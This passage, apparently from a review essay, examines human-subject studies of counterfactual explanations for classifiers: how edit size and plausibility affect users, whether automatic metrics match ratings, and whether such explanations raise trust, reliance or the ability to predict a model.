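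It may also matter that the players received counterfactuals while the students made them. The students got no feedback from the network, so they couldn't know how small a change would be enough, and the safest choice was to make the 5 unmistakable. The language models in Mayne and colleagues' study also made larger changes than they needed to when they weren't asked for a minimal edit.

However, the closest counterfactuals don't always work best for people. In studies by Förster and colleagues, which Delaney and colleagues review, people rated counterfactuals for typicality, realism and suitability, and preferred a method designed to produce more realistic results to Wachter and colleagues' method. In another study they review, Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people make sketches for a program to recognise. When the program got a sketch wrong, people said they understood the system better after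 seeing other people's sketches of the intended object, but not after seeing similar sketches of different objects. Both sets of results concern people's impressions, so they don't contradict the Alien Zoo finding about performance. Impressions in the Alien Zoo did not differ between the groups.

In a later version of the game, players had more influence over the explanations. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) compared two programs, UFCE and DiCE, that use the player's input to generate counterfactuals, and included a third group that received no explanations. Of 101 participants, 70 completed the experiment properly. Those who used UFCE performed better and understood more than the others. Because both programs used player input, the experiment doesn't show how much that input contributed to UFCE's better results.

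Much of the disagreement may come from the unit used to measure edits. The smallest edit in the game is one leaf, which a player can see and understand, while the smallest edit to an image is a slight change in one pixel, which means nothing to a viewer. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people look for small differences but measure them in meaning instead of pixels. By that standard, adding rotor blades to the helicopter is a small edit because it adds only one feature.

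Text resembles the game in that words are visible and usually have meaning. This may be why human edits to film reviews were smaller than the programs' edits in several of the comparisons above, while human edits to images were larger. The editors may also have had different instructions that affected the size of their edits to digits. Text differs from the game in that most combinations of words aren't sentences, whereas any combination of leaves is a possible diet.

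### Seven measures and 167 raters

Researchers who can't run an experiment with people usually rely on automatic measures. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such measures match people's opinions. The study used three tables of data, from which a classifier predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, or whether a patient has heart disease. One program generated all the counterfactuals with the VLK method from the digit experiment.

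The 167 participants, recruited online, rated 85 counterfactuals. Each person saw twelve, as a table with the original and altered values side by side and the changes highlighted. They answered, on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The averages were 1.87 for understandability, 2.15 for plausibility and 2.18 for satisfaction. Answers to the five questions tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers also combined them into one quality score.

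They compared the ratings with seven measures:

- *sparsity*, the number of features that changed
- *proximity*, the total size of the changes
- *closeness*, the average distance from the altered case to its five nearest training examples
- *diversity*, how unrelated the changed features are to one another
- *oracle score*, the probability one classifier gives the new label, multiplied by the probability a second classifier gives it
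- *trust score*, how much nearer the altered case is to examples of its new class than to those of any other class
- *completeness*, how far the changes cover the five features that matter most to the classifier

The trust score, which does not measure users' trust, was the only measure that correlated significantly with the combined quality score across all 85 counterfactuals. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The correlations for the other six measures were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

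Combining all three tables hides some stronger correlations, because they pointed in opposite directions:

| Data | Counterfactuals | Main correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | −0.38 to −0.64, for sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity |
| Obesity | 30 | 0.37 to 0.52, for diversity, trust score and completeness |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |

Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. The printed scale implies the reverse. On that scale 1 means "definitely yes", so a negative correlation with sparsity would mean that people liked explanations better when more features changed. The researchers may have reversed the scale before calculating the correlations, but they don't say so. The pattern differs from one table to another, but it would be unwise to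 cite the data as evidence for either small or large edits.

They also tried to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the seven measures, 127 in all, using five kinds of model. They judged the predictions on explanations that the model hadn't seen:

R² = 1 − Σ(rating − prediction)² / Σ(rating − average rating)²

A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average rating scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. Linear regression averaged −1.25, so its squared errors were more than twice as large as those from predicting the average. Random forests, the best kind of model, averaged −0.47. One random forest using three measures reached 0.33 when predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, but this was the best of 127 combinations, so the score is probably partly due to luck. Adding more measures made the predictions worse.

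The small sample partly explains these failures. Each counterfactual received about 24 ratings, a reasonable number, but the models had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per table to learn from. In the heart disease data, each model trained on 20 counterfactuals and predicted the other five. With seven measures and only 20 examples, a model can easily fit noise. The researchers calculated that the samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more within one table, so the study could easily have missed weaker ones.

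Individual raters also disagreed a lot, which lowers any measured correlation. If half of the variation in the average ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35. Because one program wrote all the counterfactuals, they may also have been too similar for the measures to separate good ones from bad. A set that included both garbled and sensible edits would be an easier test.

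The study is therefore good evidence that no single measure works everywhere, at least for lay readers of tables, but much weaker evidence that the measures are useless. Its results agree with those of the central-bank study, which was even smaller and in which none of the automatic measures correlated significantly with plausibility.

### The right edit depends on the purpose

Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou (2025) argue in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* that no single set of properties could suit everyone, because people want counterfactuals for different reasons. They distinguish three purposes and ask which properties a counterfactual must have for each. Besides plausibility, they consider *actionability*, meaning that the person can make the change.

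| Purpose | Must be plausible | Must be actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Advising someone how to get a different outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding how the system behaves | Yes | No |
| Finding weaknesses in the system | No | No |

A refused loan applicant needs advice she can follow, so telling her to change her date of birth is useless. But a change that nobody could make may be the most informative one for an engineer checking the same system for bias. Suppose one counterfactual gets the loan approved by raising the applicant's income by $10,000, and another by raising it by only $1,000 and changing her gender. This suggests that the system holds men and women to different standards, and a program limited to actionable changes would miss it. A security engineer may want to test empty fields or impossible values, and requiring plausible inputs would hide the weaknesses she is looking for.

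A "no" in the table only means that the property isn't compulsory. A plausible edit can still expose a weakness.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues argue this from examples and did not test it with users. It still helps explain the Alien Zoo result, which at first seems to conflict with the table. The game's counterfactuals were advice, and players did better without the plausibility restriction. But every diet in the game was possible, even those absent from the training data, so the restriction had no impossible advice to rule out and only made the suggested changes larger.

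The table's second row is less convincing for text. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues require edits to be plausible when the goal is to understand a system, because nonsensical edits could obscure real biases. But when MiCE changed a film's score from 7/10 to 4/10, the edit was implausible and still informative. An engineer who saw only plausible reviews might have missed the classifier's reliance on the score, since the score and the prose normally agree. For this purpose, it seems better to label implausible edits than to exclude them.

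When a counterfactual is meant as advice, the smallest change may not be the easiest for the person to make. In a pilot study with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) found that people's preferred counterfactual matched the closest one in about 64% of cases. A model that accounted for how hard each person considered the changes predicted their choices 84% of the time. For text, the difficulty might be how much a writer minds losing a particular phrase, which counting changed words doesn't measure.

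People may not always want a counterfactual. Preferences depended on the situation in *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations for automated homes. Ordinary causal explanations had the advantage of simpler language, while counterfactuals were more useful to people who wanted to change what the system did.

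## Whether counterfactual explanations raise trust

A person can like an explanation and still ignore the system's advice, so ratings of explanations do not show whether counterfactuals raise trust. Delaunay and colleagues conjecture that implausible or unreadable counterfactuals reduce trust, which assumes that an explanation can change how much people trust a classifier. Experiments on tabular data have tested this assumption, with mixed results.

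### Ranges instead of single values

Most counterfactuals give a single new value for each feature they change. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared these *point counterfactuals* with *interval counterfactuals*, which give a range of values that would all have the desired effect. For a house with 120 square metres of living space, a point counterfactual might be that a model would predict a price €50,000 lower if the house had 100 square metres. An interval counterfactual might be that the model would predict this lower price for any size between 80 and 100 square metres.

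To find a range, the program looks for the nearest house x′ that still meets the target when all its adjustable features vary a little:

x* = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′ + u) ≤ t for every u with |uᵢ| ≤ 0.05

Here f is the predicted price, t is the target price, and each feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, so each range covers 10% of the feature's full span. If living space runs from 30 to 230 square metres, the range is 20 square metres wide and centred on 90, which is further from the original house than the nearest single value. The reader sees a larger change, but also learns that houses smaller than 100 square metres would meet the target.

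The 236 participants, recruited online, were each in one of four groups. One group saw no explanations, one saw scores for how much each feature contributed to the prediction, and the other two saw point or interval counterfactuals. The "AI" was a random forest that accounted for 77% of the variation in prices in the test data. The experiment had three stages:

1. In 20 trials, participants saw ten features of a house, the AI's predicted price and any explanation. They estimated the true price and then learned what it was.
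2. In another 20 trials, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. They then saw the answers and any explanation.
3. In 30 trials, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should price the house. In half of these trials, three of the ten features were hidden.

In the third stage, which measured reliance, participants began with 100 points and lost some for every pricing error, whether the error was theirs or the AI's. A higher final score gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

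When all the features were visible, people in the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations (p < 0.01). The other two groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. The estimated regression coefficient for intervals, 3.989, multiplies the odds of choosing the AI by about 54, so someone who would otherwise choose it 20% of the time would choose it 93% of the time. The coefficient is probably this large because many participants made the same choice in nearly every trial, in which case the groups' averages could be much closer together than these percentages suggest.

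When three features were hidden, all four groups chose the AI in more than half of the trials, with no significant differences between them. People who lacked information may have turned to the AI anyway, which would leave less for an explanation to add.

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior to the other explanations, but their evidence mainly shows that intervals are better than no explanation. In the first stage, intervals reduced pricing errors significantly (coefficient −0.164, p < 0.05), while the reduction from point counterfactuals was not quite significant (−0.123, p = 0.079). The two coefficients are close, and the paper reports no significant differences between the types of explanation.

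The smaller errors in the first stage are also weak evidence of better understanding, because the AI's price was on the screen and participants could improve their estimates by staying closer to it. The interval group relied on the AI more, but when participants had to predict the AI's price themselves in the second stage, no group did significantly better than the others.

Their extra reliance probably still improved their estimates, because participants tended to make larger errors when they priced houses themselves. But everyone worked with the same model, so the experiment can't show whether people who saw intervals would also have followed a worse one.

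### Earlier results on both sides

Röber and colleagues cite *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) as evidence that counterfactuals increase trust. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022) also found an increase. Röber and colleagues cite *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2019) and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) as evidence against this. All four studies measured trust with questionnaires.

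| Study | Participants | What the explanations were about | Reported trust, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 180 | A model's confidence | Higher |
| Warren and colleagues | 127 | Whether a driver is over the alcohol limit | 26.2 against 23.1, not significant |
| Lucic and colleagues | 75 | Large errors in sales forecasts | No significant difference |
| Silva and colleagues | 286 | Suggested answers to questions about a short text | 64.7 against 63.1, not significant |

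Warren and colleagues used an alcohol-limit app like the one in Celar and Byrne's experiments. One group read counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another read causal explanations, such as that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a third read only the app's decision. On a trust scale from 8 to 40, the counterfactual group averaged 26.2, the causal group 20.2, and the group without explanations 23.1. The counterfactual group's lead was significant over the causal group (p < 0.001) but not over the group without explanations (p = 0.101). The study therefore supports the claim that counterfactuals produce more trust than causal explanations, but not the broader claim for which it is cited, that they raise trust. It doesn't rule out the broader claim, since an experiment with about 42 people per group will often miss a difference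 of this size.

Lucic and colleagues tested an explanation much like an interval counterfactual with staff of the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize and people from the University of Amsterdam. For a forecast with a large error, the explanation listed the five most important features, each with the range that would have led to a reasonable forecast. In one example, a store had advertising costs of about 18,161, while the range for a reasonable forecast was 8,290 to 15,322.

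The 44 people who saw such explanations agreed more strongly than the 31 who didn't that they understood why the model made large errors. But they did not trust the model significantly more, and they were no more willing to support its use. The study compared trust between these two groups, although Röber and colleagues object that it has no comparison with a control group. Their objection does apply to the questions about the model's behaviour, which participants answered with 81% accuracy. A more likely reason for the null result is that every explanation concerned a large error, and being reminded that the model fails could offset any trust gained from understanding it.

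Le and colleagues explained why a model was confident in a prediction. Their counterfactuals change the confidence and leave the prediction as it was. For a model with two possible answers, they define confidence as

U = |2P − 1|

where P is the probability the model gives to one of the answers. In their example, the model is 91.5% confident that a divorced or widowed service worker earns less than $50,000 a year. If the worker had been married, the prediction would have been the same but the confidence only 43.6%. In probabilities, this is a fall from about 96% to 72%.

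Participants had to pick which of three people the model would be most confident about. They saw counterfactuals in a table or a graph, or no explanation, with 30 people in each group. The researchers ran the experiment once with predictions about income and once with predictions about whether employees would leave their jobs. In both experiments, trust was higher with either format than without explanations. A random person from an explanation group would report more trust than a random person from the group without explanations in roughly 60% to 76% of cases, depending on the experiment and format.

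The paper reports p < 0.001 for all four comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with groups of 30. The researchers may have treated each person's eight answers on the trust scale as separate observations. If each person counts once, the weakest effect, for tables about income, would have a p-value of about 0.16, and the other three would still be significant at the 0.05 level. But people without explanations had little information to use in a task that deducted two points for each wrong answer, and they may have rated the model lower out of frustration.

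The studies may disagree partly because their explanations gave different amounts of information. In the studies by Warren, Silva and Röber and their colleagues, counterfactuals with a single altered case did not significantly increase trust or reliance compared with no explanation. The explanations that did increase trust or reliance were ranges, tables with several alternatives, and graphs of how the model's confidence changed across a feature's values. The ranges in the sales study are an exception, and the experiments differ in so many other ways that this pattern is only a hypothesis for further work to test.

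### Trust in the suggested change

Some studies use "trust" to mean a belief about the explanation itself. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals based on tables of data. In one, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education who works 20 hours a week must get a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was overall and scored it on seven qualities.

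Here "trust" meant believing that the suggested change would produce the desired outcome, for example that the degree would raise the woman's salary. A person could doubt this and still trust the model to predict salaries well, or believe it and distrust the model's predictions, because a counterfactual only shows what the model would predict after the change.

After excluding ten careless participants, the researchers used a linear regression to predict each person's satisfaction from their other scores. The table shows how much predicted satisfaction changes when one score rises by a point and the others stay the same. Satisfaction and all the qualities except complexity were scored from 1 to 6.

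| Quality | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Trust in the suggested change | 0.36 |
| Feasibility | 0.36 |
| Completeness | 0.17 |
| Complexity | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.07 |
| Fairness | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Understandability | −0.07 |

If two explanations differed by three points on both trust and feasibility but matched on the other five qualities, their predicted satisfaction would differ by about 2.2 points. All seven qualities together accounted for 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and the other five on their own still accounted for 58%.

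The regression also explained about 72% of the variation for counterfactuals it had not seen. Liedeker and colleagues' models failed at a similar task, but they predicted ratings from automatic measures, whereas Domnich and colleagues predicted one of a person's ratings from seven others. Someone who dislikes an explanation is likely to rate it low on everything. The group's earlier paper, *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), introduced the ratings and suggests that people judge each explanation as a whole. The coefficients therefore don't show that making a change more feasible would raise satisfaction by the amount in the table.

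The result for complexity is even harder to interpret, because a straight line can't represent a preference for the middle of a scale. Participants scored complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), and satisfied people mostly gave scores near the ideal of 0. The researchers' conclusion that extra detail need not reduce satisfaction is therefore weak support for a counterfactual that rewrites most of a text.

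The ratings suggest that people dislike counterfactuals whose changes seem unrealistic. This fits the part of the conjecture about implausible edits, but the ratings measure only satisfaction, as iFlip's did. They don't show whether people who dislike a counterfactual also think less of the classifier.

### The nearest evidence from text

None of the studies of edited texts described above tested the conjecture directly, which would require varying the plausibility or size of the edits and then measuring trust in the classifier.

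Silva and colleagues came closest to testing this, because their counterfactuals were about texts and they measured both kinds of trust. Participants read a short paragraph about an imaginary person and answered a multiple-choice question about that person's preferences or actions. A virtual agent suggested an answer. In the counterfactual group, it also named the second most likely answer and described how the scenario would have to change for that answer to become the most likely. Six other groups saw different kinds of explanation, such as similar past cases or a decision tree, and one group saw none.

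People rated the agent with counterfactuals as significantly more explainable than the agent without explanations, but trust did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The explanations also did not change how often people accepted the agent's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The agent was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions, which was enough bad advice to reveal a large effect.

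The experiment may have made trust unusually hard to build, because the researchers told participants that a different agent answered each question. The researchers also wrote all the explanations themselves and refined them in pilot studies, so the results don't show how people would react to garbled or sprawling ones.

Across all the groups, people who found the agent more explainable also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.56. This doesn't establish that clear explanations cause trust, because a participant who liked the agent could have rated it highly on both questionnaires.

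Two studies of text classifiers that predate today's large language models used explanations other than counterfactuals. *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019) asked 327 people to act as social media administrators and detect offensive tweets with the help of a classifier. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and it came with truthful explanations, nonsensical ones or none.

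Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. Good explanations could not make people trust the 3% classifier. The type of explanation made a difference only with the 76% classifier, where people who saw nonsensical explanations reported less trust than those who saw truthful ones. That result is the most favourable to the conjecture, because bad explanations did lower trust in a text classifier.

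But the explanations were bad because they were untruthful. An implausible edit can be truthful, like MiCE's change to a film's score.

Papenmeier also measured reliance, by recording how often people switched from their own label to the classifier's, and the results conflicted with reported trust. People reported the most trust in the 97% accurate classifier when it came without explanations, but they switched to its labels more often when it gave truthful ones. They also switched to its labels less often than to those of the classifier that was nearly always wrong. This may be because the thesis counts switches from a right label to a wrong one, and such an accurate classifier rarely offers a wrong label.

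The other older study, *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021), presents a classifier that explains its predictions with phrases from the text itself and from similar training examples. For a film review labelled negative because of its weak narrative, the phrases from the training data included "empty theatres" and "tumble weed". Fourteen computer science students rated how much trust the explanations for 50 film reviews inspired, and these phrases scored higher than the output of two existing methods. The study had no group without explanations, so it shows which explanations the students trusted most, but not whether any of them raised trust in the classifier.

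### When more trust is warranted

More trust helps users if they follow the system more often when it is right and no more often when it is wrong. One way to achieve this is to help them predict what the model will do. A reader who has learned that a film-review classifier relies on the numerical score can predict that it will label a glowing review negative if the writer typed 1/10 by mistake. She then has good reason to trust it less on that review and more on ordinary ones.

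Researchers test this by asking people to predict the model's output with and without an explanation. Rajagopal and colleagues gave three judges 16 reviews, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly, so the judges couldn't do well just by deciding for themselves whether a review was positive. Seeing the explanations improved their predictions by 22% on average, though the study was very small.

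Hong and Roth ran a larger test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). The explanations were the reasons GPT-4 wrote for its answers, not counterfactuals, but the test questions were counterfactual. GPT-4 answered a yes-or-no question, and 28 volunteers predicted its answer to an altered version, such as one with "some birds" in place of "all birds". They predicted first without GPT-4's reasons and then with them.

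With the reasons, the volunteers' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions, a gain that small could easily be due to chance. The largest improvement, from 76% to 82%, was on questions to which the researchers had added relevant facts. On questions rewritten by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 56% to 54%.

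The volunteers' notes suggest why the reasons helped so little. A reason was useful when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, one reason mentioned that a national programme provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer inferred from this how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Other reasons were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a plausible detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

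Language models are a poor substitute for human participants in this test. When Hong and Roth had two models make the predictions, the reasons raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one. Both gains were far larger than those for people. On questions that both people and models answered, their predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

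Trust and the ability to predict a model don't necessarily rise together. In the alcohol-limit experiment, people who saw counterfactuals predicted the app's decisions better than those who saw no explanations (63.6% against 59.0%, p = 0.003), but their trust in it was not significantly higher. In the house-price experiment, people who saw intervals relied more on the AI but were not significantly better at predicting it.

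Researchers could run the same test with edited texts. For instance, they could show people MiCE's edit to the score, then ask how the classifier would label a harsh review that ends with 9/10.
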